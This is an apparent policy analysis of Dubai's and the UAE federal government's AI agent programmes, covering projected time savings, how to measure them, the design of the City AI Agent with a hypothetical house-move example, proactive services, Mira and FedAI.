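Accuracy figures also depend on what counts as a task. Suppose a leave request takes ten steps and an agent gets each one wrong 1% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, almost 10% of requests will contain at least one. An official who counted each step as a task could truthfully report 99% accuracy while about one employee in ten had to ask for a correction.

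Checking the agents' work takes time even when the work is right. If officers spent 86 seconds reviewing each task, they would use up all 812,000 hours of the projected saving. A 20-second glance at every task would take about 189,000 hours. Checking one task in ten for two minutes would take about 113,000 hours. If 1% of all tasks also needed half-hour repairs on top of those two-minute checks, the net saving would be about 529,000 hours.

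Digital Dubai therefore can't promise both the full saving and a human check on every step. It could put the checks where they matter most, with an officer approving each payment but not each lookup that led to it. This would keep most of the saving if approval takes no longer than it did before the agents were introduced. Approval might take longer, because a careful officer now has to check work that a colleague used to vouch for.

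These deductions are valid only if 812,000 hours is a gross figure. If Digital Dubai has already subtracted time for review and repair, the formula would subtract it twice.

### What officials would have to publish

The most important missing figure is the baseline, or how long the same work took before the agents. A 2026 baseline would be more useful than an older one, because GRP already had digital forms and Digital Dubai had already tried software robots on some of the same paperwork. A comparison with a clerk handling paper would attribute to the agents savings that earlier software made years ago.

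WAM also doesn't explain how the savings were estimated. The figures may come from timing staff at work, managers' estimates or a supplier's sales material, which differ greatly in reliability. Nor does WAM give a year by which the agents are to reach the annual rate. If that rate depends on all 85 entities using all the relevant agents, the saving in the first year could be a small fraction of the target.

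WAM doesn't mention any plan to audit the result. This worries me less than it might if officials had no means of doing it.

Dubai already has a system that could help check the projected savings. In August 2026, Ata reported in *Dubai rolls out single workforce productivity system across 32 government entities* that the human resources department was applying one method of measuring productivity across the 32 entities. The department began with a pilot in 2020, and an Executive Council resolution made the method standard in 2025. The method links each entity's staff and money to the services it produces. According to a Middle East AI News newsletter item written with AI assistance, the first phase compares the services delivered with workforce size, salaries and working hours. Entities supply the data, and the human resources department validates the results.

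This system could provide a before-and-after comparison, but officials have announced no link between it and the 93 agents. It covers 32 entities, while the savings target covers 85. It also measures the output of government services, so a faster invoice check inside a finance office may never show up in it. The biggest difficulty is that a 0.6% change in working hours would be too small to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year changes, such as a hiring round or a busy tourist season.

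A better test would measure work directly in the finance, personnel and purchasing offices. Digital Dubai could give an agent to a randomly chosen half of the entities first and compare them with the other half for six months. GRP should already record when an invoice arrives and when the department pays it. Observers would still have to time a sample of staff, because a clerk may spend only four minutes on an invoice that waits three weeks in a queue. Paying that invoice sooner would help the supplier but save little staff time.

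The results would fit naturally in the annual report on AI in Dubai, which Digital Dubai and Dubai Future Foundation released at the retreat. Emarat Al Youm's *Digital Dubai reveals more than 90 AI applications in operation* (2026) says one of the report's purposes is to measure how technology affects government services. The agents could have been running for most of a year by the time the next edition comes out.

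### Measured savings elsewhere

In a British government trial from October to December 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2025) reported an average saving of 26 minutes per person per day. Over 225 working days, that comes to almost 98 hours a year, about nine times the saving per employee Dubai is aiming for.

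The trial is only weak evidence that Dubai's target is cautious, because the civil servants estimated the 26 minutes themselves. People are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help, and they notice the email that Copilot drafted in ten seconds more readily than the five minutes they spent correcting it. The trial also had no comparison group doing the same jobs without the software.

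The UK Department for Business and Trade looked more closely at its own pilot, which gave Copilot licences to 1,000 staff over the same three months. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot in the Department for Business and Trade* (2025) combined surveys and interviews with observed tasks that compared users with non-users. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better, made slides faster but worse, and analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive. They cautioned that they had collected little data on that question, so the finding does not show that Copilot had no effect on productivity.

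Neither trial is a close match for the 93 agents. Copilot responds when a person prompts it, and that person then has to read and use the answer. An agent that matches invoices overnight could save time without anyone opening a program. Such work is also more uniform than a civil servant's day, which should make it easier to automate and measure. The weak result on spreadsheets is still a reason for caution about finance work, although the models of late 2024 were far less capable than those of late 2026.

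The federal ministry's robots do work more like that of Dubai's agents, and their 39,000 hours of savings are a reported result, while Dubai has only a target. But the ministry didn't publish its method for calculating the savings either.

The nearest example of an organisation already running agents in these fields is ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company. According to Dubai Protocol, the website of Dubai's protocol department, ADNOC has more than 115 agents in areas including personnel, finance, purchasing and auditing. Staff have also built 3,000 agentic models for their own jobs, and use of Agentic AI reached 80% over 90 days. These figures measure adoption, and an employee who uses an agent counts towards the 80% whether or not it saves time.

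Dubai could easily make the same mistake, and its figure would look more convincing because software can count finished tasks exactly. The simplest way to report on the target is to multiply that count by an assumed 86 seconds per task. A dashboard built this way would show 812,000 hours saved once the agents completed 34 million tasks, even if government clerks worked the same hours and got no more done. Any announcement that Dubai has met its target should therefore include evidence on staff time that doesn't depend on the number of tasks.

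### Where the freed hours would go

Officials talk about improving employees' work rather than cutting staff. Al Bayan reported that at the October workshop for personnel managers, Khalifa Al Marri of Digital Dubai said technology should simplify procedures and let staff concentrate on tasks that add value. Eman Saleh bin Khatem of the human resources department said investment in AI had to accompany investment in people. She also wanted personnel departments to plan ahead for the skills the government will need.

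The main practical commitment is AI+, the programme to train 50,000 employees. Digital Dubai runs it with the human resources department and the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence. It has separate courses for leaders, chief AI officers, managers, people in charge of services, and ordinary employees. According to Dubai Media Office, ordinary employees learn to write instructions for AI models and automate tasks with agents. Managers learn to find uses for AI in their teams and allocate resources. The course for people in charge of services includes measuring a project's impact, the skill needed to find out whether the 93 agents work.

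Training takes working time as well. Two eight-hour days for each of 50,000 employees would add up to 800,000 hours, nearly all of the 812,000 hours the agents are projected to save in a year. The Media Office doesn't say how long the courses are, and they cover much more than the 93 agents, so not all of that time should be counted against the agents' savings. Training is also largely a one-off, while the savings are meant to recur every year. The comparison mostly shows that 812,000 hours is a small amount of time for a workforce this large.

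Neither the launch of the agents nor the AI+ announcement includes a plan to cut posts or a promise to keep them. The equivalent of 450 full-time posts, about five per entity, only illustrates the total saving. Whether departments could cut that many posts depends on how the saving is spread. No department can remove a job if 75,000 people each save three minutes a day, but a team of six might manage with five if most of the saving falls on clerks who enter invoices and create supplier records.

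The second case is more likely for these agents, since they work in three administrative fields. Even then, a department could let the sixth clerk leave without a replacement, move that person to other work, or keep the whole team to clear a backlog. The first option saves cash. The others may be better for the public, but the Dh151 million would then be only an estimate of the value of the time saved.

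The government can use the productivity system to act on such differences. Ata writes that the system is meant to support decisions on staffing and spending. A finance office that handled the same number of invoices in fewer hours could look overstaffed, and an entity's leaders might respond by leaving vacancies unfilled. That would affect applicants for junior administrative jobs more than the clerks already in them. This is a guess about how a careful employer would behave, and Dubai has announced no such policy.

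The time AI saves could also lead to higher expectations for the employees who stay. In *AI evaluates the performance of Dubai government employees*, Al Washahi (2026) interviewed Abdullah Al Falasi, head of the human resources department. Despite the headline, the department is still studying whether AI could measure employees' productivity and record their achievements more accurately, a question it returned to after two years of work on a new performance review system. Al Falasi hopes this would reduce disagreements between staff and managers.

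Such a system would need a standard for how much work a person should finish in a day, and that standard would have to change once agents handle the routine steps. A clerk left with only the difficult invoices will process fewer per hour, and a measure that ignored the added difficulty would score the clerk as less productive.

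## How the City AI Agent is meant to handle a resident's request

Officials have said what the City AI Agent should do, but they haven't published its design. They want it to understand what a resident needs, carry out tasks, coordinate procedures across government entities, and sometimes act before the resident asks. Anything more specific, such as the order of the steps or what the software may do on its own, is inference from how agents work and from the services Dubai already has.

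### What officials have said

According to Saseendran, "AI agents" will do this work "through a single, seamless experience", which suggests that a resident would talk to one assistant while several agents worked behind it. The system's name suggests one piece of software instead, and iFynx, a company that builds apps in the region, describes it that way in a blog post, *Dubai City AI Agent Approved* (2026). The design with several agents is more likely, because departments have already begun choosing services of their own to hand to agents.

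In Emarat Al Youm's Arabic wording, the government is to complete procedures "through the entities concerned". If officials chose those words carefully, each department will keep making its own decisions, and the City AI Agent will send it a complete application. The department that registers tenancies, for example, would still decide whether a lease is valid.

Hamad Al Mansoori of Digital Dubai told reporters that the government would address needs "comprehensively and proactively", and TAG 91.1 describes AI systems that anticipate what people need. Neither gives an example, so "proactively" could mean anything from a reminder about an expiring permit to an application the agent files by itself.

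Sheikh Hamdan went further and spoke of a government that "fundamentally redesigns the way it operates around AI capabilities". Taken literally, this means changing the procedures as well as helping residents get through them. An agent can make a bad procedure tolerable. If two departments ask for the same lease, an agent can upload it twice in seconds, which leaves little reason to abolish the duplicate request. Dubai has a separate policy for redesigning procedures, called Services 360. Sheikh Hamdan said 1,474 services were redesigned in its first three years, Emarat Al Youm reported in July 2026.

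Four days after the approval, iFynx could find no way for outside developers to connect to the system.

### What residents use now

The main existing service is DubaiNow, the government's app for everyday business. Ibrahim (2026) reports in Al Bayan's *Dubai in numbers* that it has more than 380 services and 2.4 million users.

On 1 April 2026 Sheikh Hamdan gave all government entities a year to move their services for individuals and businesses onto what Dubai Media Office calls a unified digital platform. Khaleej Times' *Dubai to unify all digital services for individuals, companies within a year* (2026) describes this as several specialised platforms, with Digital Dubai coordinating the work. DubaiNow is to be the channel for individuals. According to Gulf News' *More than 180 new services are set to be added to 'DubaiNow'*, the new services should all be in place by the end of February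 2027. That would bring the app to at least 560 services, if Digital Dubai doesn't merge or drop any.

The DubaiNow app has 560 services, and a resident who is moving home has to know which ones the move involves, find each of them and use them in the right order. The City AI Agent is supposed to do this for the resident. DubaiNow must already have ways to send applications to departments, and the agent could use the same connections. It might also appear as a feature of DubaiNow, although neither Saseendran nor TAG 91.1 reports where residents would find it.

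Dubai has a chatbot called DubaiAI, and some departments have introduced their own assistants. Dubai Municipality has an AI spokesperson that people can talk to in Arabic, English, Urdu and Chinese (Saseendran, *Meet Saeed, your new AI spokesperson for Dubai Municipality*, June 2026). Saeed Mohammed Al Tayer, chief executive of the electricity and water authority, claims that it was the first utility in the world to offer its services through AI platforms. Its customers completed 7.4 million digital transactions in the first half of 2026, or about 41,000 a day, according to Emarat Al Youm's *7.4 million digital transactions by Dubai electricity customers* (2026). These assistants are useful, but a resident still has to know which department to ask.

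In the spring, Digital Dubai was already working on something closer to the City AI Agent. The projects Sheikh Hamdan reviewed before giving the April order included "conversational service agents", according to SceneNow's *Dubai to Unify All Government Services Into a Single Digital Platform*. These may be early versions of the system he approved in November, but no official has publicly said so.

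The day after the approval, Emarat Al Youm reported that Dubai had come first, with a full score, in the United Nations' 2026 index of local governments' online services. Because that score can't rise any further, the index can't show whether the City AI Agent makes life easier for residents. Evidence of that will have to come from other measures, such as the time a family spends on moving home.

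### The steps a request would need

The 93 agents share GRP, but the City AI Agent would have to work with the separate systems where departments keep records on residents. Officials have not published the steps it would follow, so the sequence below is what any system of this kind would need.

| Step | What Dubai already has | What is missing or unpublished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understand the request | DubaiAI and departments' own assistants | A way to turn one sentence into the right set of procedures |
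| Confirm identity | UAE Pass, the national digital identity | Rules on what an agent may do in a resident's name |
| Fetch records | Digital records in each department | Rules on which records the agent may combine |
| Plan the order | Hundreds of services in one app | A list of which procedures depend on which |
| Submit applications | Online applications to departments | Connections that let an agent apply |
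| Take payment | Paid services that already work online | Spending limits, and refunds when a later step fails |
| Report back | An app with 2.4 million users | One case number that covers every department |
| Hand over to a person | Staff in each department | An office responsible for the whole case |

Current AI models can handle the first step fairly easily. They can work out what "we're moving next month" means in any of the languages that Dubai Municipality's assistant uses. It is harder to account for details the resident leaves out. For example, most of the procedures change if the new home is in another emirate. A good agent would ask one or two questions before opening any records.

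UAE Pass can show a department who the resident is, but the department also needs to know that the resident has authorised the agent to apply. A sensible authorisation would work like a narrow power of attorney that names the procedures, sets a maximum sum and expires on a fixed date. Without a shared form of authorisation, each department might send the resident its own approval request, and the resident would have as many screens to tap through as before.

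Fetching records raises a similar problem, because an agent that arranges a house move might draw on property, electricity and family records that different departments collected for different reasons. Dubai already shares medical records at a large scale through a platform called Nabidh, which, according to Ibrahim, connects 2,234 facilities and holds 11.8 million records. But a doctor who opens a patient's file uses medical information for a medical purpose. The agent could limit the intrusion by asking departments for answers instead of files. For example, the electricity authority needs to know whether a person is the registered tenant of a flat, but not how much the rent is, so a yes or no from the property register would be enough.

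Officials were still working on this data in June 2026, when Digital Dubai brought departments together at an event where data readiness for AI was one of four themes, according to Annahar's *Dubai Unveils New Roadmap for AI-Powered Public Services and Digital Integration* (2026). The departments agreed on plans for each theme, named the entities responsible and arranged regular follow-up. The plans are a good sign for the City AI Agent, but they also suggest that much of the data wasn't ready five months before Sheikh Hamdan approved the agent.

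A language model is probably the wrong tool for most of the planning. If one procedure must always come before another, someone can write that rule down once, and ordinary code can follow it every time. The model is more useful when a case departs from the usual order. Listing the rules would take a lot of dull work in many departments, but it would be worth doing even if Dubai never built the agent, because staff and residents could use the list too.

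### Dubai Nexus and the connections between departments

Dubai Nexus might connect the departments, although this is a guess. Officials have said only that it supports the City AI Agent's development.

The guess is based on the name, since a nexus is a link or central point, and on what the City AI Agent would need. If each of 85 entities had to exchange records directly with every other one, the government would need 3,570 links (85 × 84 ÷ 2). With a central exchange, it would need 85, one for each entity. The exchange could also check authorisations and log who asked for which record, but a fault or break-in there could affect every department at once.

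The name Dubai Nexus could equally describe a shared data store or a dashboard where managers monitor the city's services. Until Digital Dubai publishes a description, it shouldn't count as evidence that the connections exist.

### An illustration: a family moves home

Suppose a family of four is moving from one rented flat in Dubai to another on 1 March. They need to register their tenancy, move their electricity and water, and update their address. The family, dates, fees and order of steps in this example are hypothetical.

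On 10 February the mother writes to the agent in Urdu that the family is moving. The agent asks whether the new flat is in Dubai and whose name is on the lease. The lease and the electricity account are both in her husband's name, so her own UAE Pass isn't enough and the agent has to ask him to confirm the request. An agent that can identify only one person at a time would fail at this step, which most families would need.

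The agent then reads the lease and plans the work. In this example the electricity authority accepts only registered tenants, so the registration has to come first. The agent can prepare the other applications while it waits. It also has to interpret "move our electricity" sensibly. If it closes the old account and opens the new one on the same morning, the family may have no electricity on its last night of packing. A better plan is to keep both accounts open for two days and show the family the small extra cost beforehand.

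The agent shows the couple one summary:

- register the new tenancy (Dh200);
- open the new electricity and water account on 28 February (Dh2,000 deposit);
- close the old account on 2 March and return its deposit;
- update the family's address.

The family approves the list once, but the agent shouldn't collect all Dh2,200 straight away. If the tenancy application fails, the family would have paid a deposit on a flat it can't yet prove it rents. It would be safer to take each fee when the department accepts the application. This may be awkward for the government, which had no single treasury account with automated payments in 2022. If that is still true, someone would have to divide a combined payment among departments and reverse part of it when a step failed.

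Suppose the owner's name on the lease doesn't match the name in the property register. The mismatch could be a spelling difference between Arabic and English, or fraud. The agent should stop and pass the case to an official, together with the lease, the register entry and a list of what it has done. If it hands over only the failed step, the official won't know that a family of four needs electricity on 28 February. The agent should also hold back the electricity application and tell the family who has the case and when to expect an answer.

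Some of the technology for this exists. Ibrahim writes that Dubai REST, the emirate's property platform, handles transactions entirely online, from sales to property management. The electricity authority is clearly used to digital requests as well. But nobody has publicly shown software that uses the result from one of them to start work at the other.

### Where Dubai's systems end

The tenancy and the utilities fall under Dubai's government, which can order its entities to connect them. Several bodies may hold the family's address, however. Dubai's departments can update their own records, but the emirate doesn't control any address in the family's residence records because residence is a federal matter.

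The City AI Agent could still help by preparing the federal application or sending the family to the right federal service. To submit the application, the agent would need the federal government's permission and a connection to its systems, and officials announced neither on 18 November. UAE Pass, as a national identity, might make that connection easier because it can identify the same person to both governments. The federal government also plans its own assistant, Mira, for March 2027, and the two systems could in principle pass cases to each other.

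The boundary matters most to foreign residents, because their right to live in Dubai depends on a federal permit. If the agent reports that the move is complete when it has updated only the emirate's records, the family's federal file could still show the old address, and they would have no reason to check it. The agent should therefore also list clearly the steps it hasn't done.

### The programme to build agents for public services

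The most concrete preparation is Dubai Future Foundation's October programme, which The National called an accelerator for public-facing services. It involves 33 entities and more than 300 possible uses. Khalfan Belhoul, the foundation's chief executive, linked the programme to Sheikh Hamdan's wish for Dubai to lead the world in adopting agentic AI in all government services.

Many participants have little experience of running AI. In November, Emarat Al Youm reported AI applications in use at only 20 entities. If that count is complete, at least 13 of the programme's 33 entities had none. Going from no AI applications to an agent that can change official records is a big step, so it makes sense that the programme aims for early prototypes before finished services.

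The choice of prototypes will affect how much the programme contributes to the City AI Agent. A department that wants a quick success will probably choose something it controls completely, such as renewing one kind of permit. That would help residents, but it wouldn't test whether two departments can share a case. The organisers could get more from the first phase by reserving some places for procedures that cross departments, even if those prototypes take longer and fail more often. Neither The National nor Al Bayan reports how the organisers will choose the prototypes.

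Another risk is that the 33 agents won't be able to work together. Several private companies are to help develop them, and each may record cases or ask for approval in its own way. Al Mansoori seems aware of this, since he told Al Bayan that no single entity could create the future of digital government and that entities needed to share experience, data and capabilities. A common format for handing over cases would be much easier to agree on now than to add once the companies have finished.

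Yousuf Al Shaibani, who heads the emirate's electronic security centre, wants security included from the planning stage. He pointed to rules that departments already have, Dubai's information security regulation and its AI security policy. These should help with one of the harder problems in the illustration, how a department can verify that a request comes from an agent a resident has authorised.

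### GITEX 2026

The public's next chance to see any of this is at the technology fair GITEX, where Digital Dubai's pavilion is due to run from 8 to 11 December 2026 at Expo City Dubai. Menon's preview of 6 December, *Dubai brings 50-plus entities together at GITEX 2026 to showcase AI vision*, reports that more than 50 public and private organisations will take part, including Dubai Municipality and the electricity and water authority. The pavilion's theme is "Digitalisation for a Simpler Life", and its organisers want to make procedures less visible in people's lives.

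The preview lists interactive displays, practical examples and the launch of new government projects, but not a demonstration of the City AI Agent. The examples are of how technology "could" change public services, so they may include mock-ups as well as working systems.

If Digital Dubai does show the agent, the most informative demonstration would include a request with an error in it. For example, a visitor could submit a lease with the wrong owner's name to see whether the software detects the error, stops the later steps and passes a usable file to an official. That is much harder to achieve than a smooth conversation ending in a message that a tenancy has been registered, which almost any team can prepare. Visitors could also ask whether the records on the screen come from live departmental systems or from test data.

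### Acting before a resident asks

Digital Dubai presents proactive service as the main change, with the government predicting what people need instead of responding to requests. Officials use "proactive" both for predicting a need and for acting on it, which are very different. In the case of the moving family, an agent could do at least three things without being asked.

| What the agent does | Example | Data it needs | Result of a mistake |
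| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reminds | Messages the tenant 60 days before the lease ends | The end date and a phone number | An unnecessary message |
| Prepares | Fills in a renewal for the tenant to approve | The lease and identity details | A form to correct or delete |
| Acts | Closes the electricity account when the lease ends | Evidence that the family has left | A family without power |

A reminder needs very little new data, since the department that registered the lease already has its end date. To predict that a family will move before the lease record indicates it, an agent might combine records of a child's birth, a new job and a change of school. The departments that hold those records didn't collect them to predict where people will live.

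Such guesses would also often be wrong. Suppose 1% of DubaiNow's 2.4 million users move in a given month, and a prediction system finds 90% of them while wrongly selecting only 5% of everyone else, which would be impressive. It would select 21,600 people who are moving and 118,800 who aren't, so about 85% of its messages would go to people who are staying. This might be acceptable if the agent only asked politely whether they were moving, but it would be disastrous if the agent closed their accounts.

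Consent is also harder to arrange for proactive services. When a resident asks for help with a move, the agent can ask which records it may use. A proactive service starts without a request, so the resident has to agree in advance or the government needs another legal basis for using the data. One broad permission at sign-up would be easy to collect but would tell residents little about what they had accepted. A better system would ask separately about each kind of help, such as lease reminders or school places, and let people withdraw consent later. Each adult in a household would also need a say over their own records.

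Residents also need a realistic way to refuse predictions. If DubaiNow becomes the only convenient way to deal with the government, a resident who refuses them should still be able to register a tenancy in the app. Otherwise people will agree to predictions because they need the app.

The case for proactive service is strongest for people who don't know what to ask for. A newcomer may not know that a procedure exists until they are fined, and someone caring for a sick parent may forget a deadline. Neither an app nor a chatbot helps people who don't think to use it. Belhoul argues that agents will make departments better at predicting the services people want. This is plausible for routine deadlines, although departments hardly need AI to predict those.

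However, some people would rather the government didn't notice changes in their lives. A woman who has left her husband may not want an agent to suggest updating the family's address, especially if the message also goes to him. A foreign resident who has lost a job may worry about which department will find out, since the right to stay depends on a permit. Strong security wouldn't solve either problem, because it only keeps outsiders away from the data and these residents are worried about what the government itself does with it.

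Dubai could get most of the benefit with little of the risk by starting with reminders based on dates that a department already holds. Residents could choose whether the agent also prepares applications. Acting without a resident's specific approval is hard to justify for anything that costs money or takes away a service, however accurate the prediction. It may be acceptable for harmless changes, such as extending a free registration that the resident can cancel at any time.

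## Similar government agents in the UAE and abroad

The UAE's federal government wants to use AI agents in half of its work by 2028. It also plans a public assistant, Mira, that would do for federal services roughly what the City AI Agent is meant to do for Dubai's. Abu Dhabi, the capital, already has an app that acts for residents without waiting for a request, and Ukraine, Albania and Britain have tried narrower systems. These governments have published very few test results, though they have set many targets.

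### Half of the federal government

In a statement on the Dubai Media Office website on 23 April 2026, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announced a federal target of moving 50% of government sectors and services to agentic AI within two years "for autonomous execution and decision-making". Middle East AI News' *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government* describes systems that would manage operations and execute decisions "without human intervention".

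The target covers only the federal government, so an agent in a Dubai finance office shouldn't count towards it. Aletihad (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that Mohammad Al Gergawi, the Minister of Cabinet Affairs, presented it as a federal target in May.

It is much harder to work out what does count, because officials keep changing the list of things they will halve. In April the list was "sectors and services". By August it was "operations, services, and tasks", according to *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026), a state news agency text on Webindia123. The version the Cabinet approved in November has "operations, services and procedures". No version defines its terms, and the choice of unit can change the result enormously.

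Suppose the ten busiest of a ministry's 100 services receive 90% of all applications. The ministry could meet a target of half its services by converting the 50 least-used ones to agents, although those would handle less than 6% of applications. Converting the ten busiest instead would help far more people but miss the target, because it would cover only a tenth of services. Half of "sectors" is even vaguer, since a single appointment-booking agent might be enough to count health as covered.

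The government would also have to decide how much of a service an agent must do for the service to count. The November wording refers to models "supported by" Agentic AI, which is weaker than April's reference to autonomous decisions. An agent could support a service by finding a document for a clerk, or by taking an application and sending it to the same clerk as before. All federal entities have orders to connect their services to Mira, and if a connection is enough to count, the government could pass 50% without changing how its staff handle those services.

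A stricter measure would be the share of applications in which an agent does most of the work that staff used to do. Calculating it would require a record of what the agent and staff each did in every case, which a well-built agent should produce anyway.

*UAE to shift 50% of government services to AI within two years* (2026), from India's public broadcaster News On AIR, reports that the UAE government will assess federal entities on how quickly they adopt AI tools, redesign their processes and bring the new systems into daily work. Rewarding speed encourages entities to convert the easiest services first. This is a reasonable way to learn, but it makes the number of converted services a poor measure of how much has changed.

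The deadline is also somewhat unclear. Two years from the announcement is April 2028, but officials were still saying "within two years" in late November 2026. Counting from then would move the deadline seven months later, to late November 2028.

### The first four federal agents

The federal government launched its first four agents on 20 May 2026, at a retreat in Abu Dhabi for more than 400 ministers, officials and media figures. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* briefly describes each one.

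| Federal agent | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Procurement | Supports purchasing teams and streamlines the search for suppliers |
| Tax auditing | Improves the checking of data and the review of tax files |
| Customer happiness | Finds information for staff who answer the public |
| Technical support | Manages IT services and helps technical teams fix faults |

The four agents have modest jobs. Three help employees do their work, and only the technical support agent "manages" anything. The customer happiness agent doesn't talk to customers. A month after promising autonomous decisions, the government started with assistants for its own staff, which was probably the right choice.

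The Media Office's descriptions are still more specific than anything Dubai has published about its 93 agents. The number of agents is also a bad basis for comparison. The federal government counts one procurement agent, but another government could split the same work among ten, including separate agents for specifications, supplier searches and bid comparisons. Dubai's 93 agents might therefore do much more than the federal government's four, or about the same amount.

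### The November strategy and FedAI

On 25 November 2026, a week after Dubai's announcement, the UAE Cabinet approved a strategy for the whole federal programme. Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) lists five numerical targets:

- agents supporting 50% of government operations, services and procedures;
- training for 80,000 federal employees;
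- at least 90% of Agentic AI models and systems running inside secure government infrastructure;
- at least 50% less time to carry out government operations and develop strategies;
- a 90% improvement in the quality and accuracy of government outputs.

The training target is the easiest to check. The accuracy target may be impossible to check as written, because accuracy can't rise by 90% if, for example, 95% of a ministry's decisions are already correct. The Cabinet may mean that errors should fall by 90%, which would leave 0.5% of this ministry's decisions wrong. It may also mean that outputs should be 90% accurate, which is lower than the ministry's current accuracy. Either way, someone has to measure the present error rate first.

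The time target probably measures something different from Dubai's projection that the 93 agents will save about 0.6% of employees' time. A permit can be issued in half the days without saving staff any work, so the target may not be far more ambitious than Dubai's, even though it looks that way.

The Cabinet also approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal entities can build and run agents. Its National AI Gateway is to be the single secure point of access. In a typical gateway design, a ministry's software sends each request to the gateway, which checks that the ministry has permission, passes the request to a suitable AI model and keeps a log. The ministry doesn't need its own contract with every model supplier, and the government can cut off a faulty model in one place. Entities can also share what they build, so one ministry could adapt another's procurement agent. Dubai has had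 its own shared AI platform since October 2025, and officials haven't announced any link between the two.

Two days later, Sheikh Hamdan, in his federal role, announced FedAI's first 17 partners, according to Gokulan (2026), in *UAE's next AI leap*. Faisal (2026), in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*, names five of them: Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Google Cloud and the UAE company Arabic.AI. Officials call the platform "sovereign", which probably means that the government controls where the systems run and who can see the data, not that the UAE makes all the technology, since four of these five companies are foreign. The 90% target fits this reading, but it leaves room for up to a tenth of systems to run elsewhere, and it would matter a good deal which systems those were.

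The government announced a separate group of nine training partners on the same day. *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) lists them as Etisalat, Inception42, Presight, ai71, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Accenture. At least three companies are in both groups and will teach officials to use a kind of product they also sell. That is normal in the software business, but officials will also need to learn when an agent is the wrong tool, and a supplier has little reason to emphasize that.

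### Mira

Mira is the federal system most like the City AI Agent. Sheikh Mohammed launched it on 23 November 2026 at Expo City Dubai, five days after his son approved the Dubai system, though nobody can use Mira until March 2027.

Al Bayan has the fullest account, in Arabic. Sheikh Mohammed described a personal assistant on the phone of every citizen, resident and visitor. People would ask for a service in ordinary language, and Mira would carry it out, coordinate with the entities concerned and supply official documents at any hour. He gave examples, which is more than officials did for the City AI Agent:

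- a parent asks how a child is doing at a government school;
- a patient keeps track of appointments and talks to a doctor by phone;
- an investor renews contracts;
- a pensioner asks about a pension payment;
- a citizen renews a passport or identity card.

These tasks differ a lot in difficulty. The parent and the pensioner only need a record looked up, which a good chatbot with access to the right file could do. A passport renewal changes an official record and produces a document that other countries rely on. If Mira's first version handles only lookups, it will still be useful, but Dubai won't learn much from it about running an agent that takes actions.

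According to Al Bayan, Mira will help people find the right service and complete the steps it requires, which can include reviewing data, confirming requests and finishing the transaction. The confirmation step is encouraging because it suggests that a person will see an application before it is submitted, but the newspaper doesn't specify who confirms what, and the requirements may vary by service.

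*UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027* (Saseendran, 2026) reports that the first services will cover residency, identity documents, passport renewals, education and healthcare. The rest will follow in phases, with the aim of having all UAE government services on Mira by the end of 2027. Mohamed Rashid bin Taliah, an assistant minister, said Mira would process requirements proactively, use information that government entities already hold, prepare the necessary documents and present them on the customer's behalf.

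Nine months is a short time to expand from a priority group to everything, but the Cabinet has ordered executive teams to be formed and told every federal entity to connect its services by Cabinet-approved deadlines. Gulf News doesn't give the dates. Dubai announced no such order for the City AI Agent on 18 November. The closest equivalent is its April instruction to move services onto shared digital platforms within a year.

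Outside experts have suggested better measures of Mira than the number of services it offers. In Naeem's collection of reactions in Al Bayan, Al-Sayed Bakhit, a professor at Zayed University, suggests measuring the time Mira saves, the steps it removes and the share of transactions it completes at the first attempt. Saleh Al Hammouri, an adviser at the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government, would add the number of procedures it eliminates and how much people trust it. The first-attempt completion rate is the best of these measures for an agent, because it falls whenever the software misunderstands a request, picks the wrong form or leaves out a document. Dubai could use the same measure for the City AI Agent.

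### Two assistants for one resident

Officials have not explained how Mira and the City AI Agent will divide or share a Dubai resident's requests. The reports on the two systems appeared within a week of each other and describe them in nearly the same words, but they don't mention which requests each system will handle or how one could transfer a case to the other.

The closest evidence on whether Mira also covers Dubai's services is the headline of Aletihad's Arabic report on the Cabinet meeting, which calls Mira the "unified and exclusive" platform for the services of the UAE Government. "UAE Government" normally means the federal government, and Sheikh Mohammed's order went to federal entities. If so, Mira would be the only channel for federal services, and the City AI Agent could handle Dubai's.

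Mira's "exclusive" role could complicate tasks that involve both federal and Dubai services, though. If only Mira can submit the federal part of a family's house move, the City AI Agent would have to pass that part to Mira, along with the new address and the family's permission to use it. Otherwise the family would have to explain the same move to two assistants.

Al Hammouri told Naeem that Mira would make it easier to link federal and local services. He may well be right, but he is an academic adviser commenting on the launch, and he didn't describe a mechanism. Saseendran's phrase "all UAE government services" could also include the emirates' services, if read loosely. If Mira did cover them, the City AI Agent would be partly redundant or become a specialist agent behind Mira.

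Sheikh Hamdan is well placed to settle this, since he approved the City AI Agent and attended both the launch of Mira and the Cabinet meeting two days later. It would be simplest for residents if they could start with either assistant and have it pass on any request it can't handle. The two governments would need to agree on a shared case number and on what information the assistants may exchange. They would also have to decide which one residents should contact when something goes wrong.

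### Abu Dhabi's TAMM

Abu Dhabi's AI services for residents are further along than those of Dubai or the federal government. *Abu Dhabi's AI-native government runs daily life* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the emirate's services app, TAMM, can renew an identity card, book a doctor and pay a parking fine, sometimes before the user asks. The Abu Dhabi Media Office says the current version, TAMM 4.0, predicts decisions for routine approvals and compliance checks. The office counts more than 100 uses of AI across over 40 government entities.

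Wesam Lootah, who heads Abu Dhabi's digital government body, calls AutoGov the world's first AI public servant. Fast Company Middle East reports that it renews trade licences, manages disability card renewals and processes routine utility payments without the user filling in a form or making a request. This goes further than sending reminders or preparing forms. Paying a utility bill this way is similar to a direct debit, provided the customer agreed to it beforehand. Renewing a trade licence automatically is trickier, because an owner who is about to close the business may not want to pay for another year.

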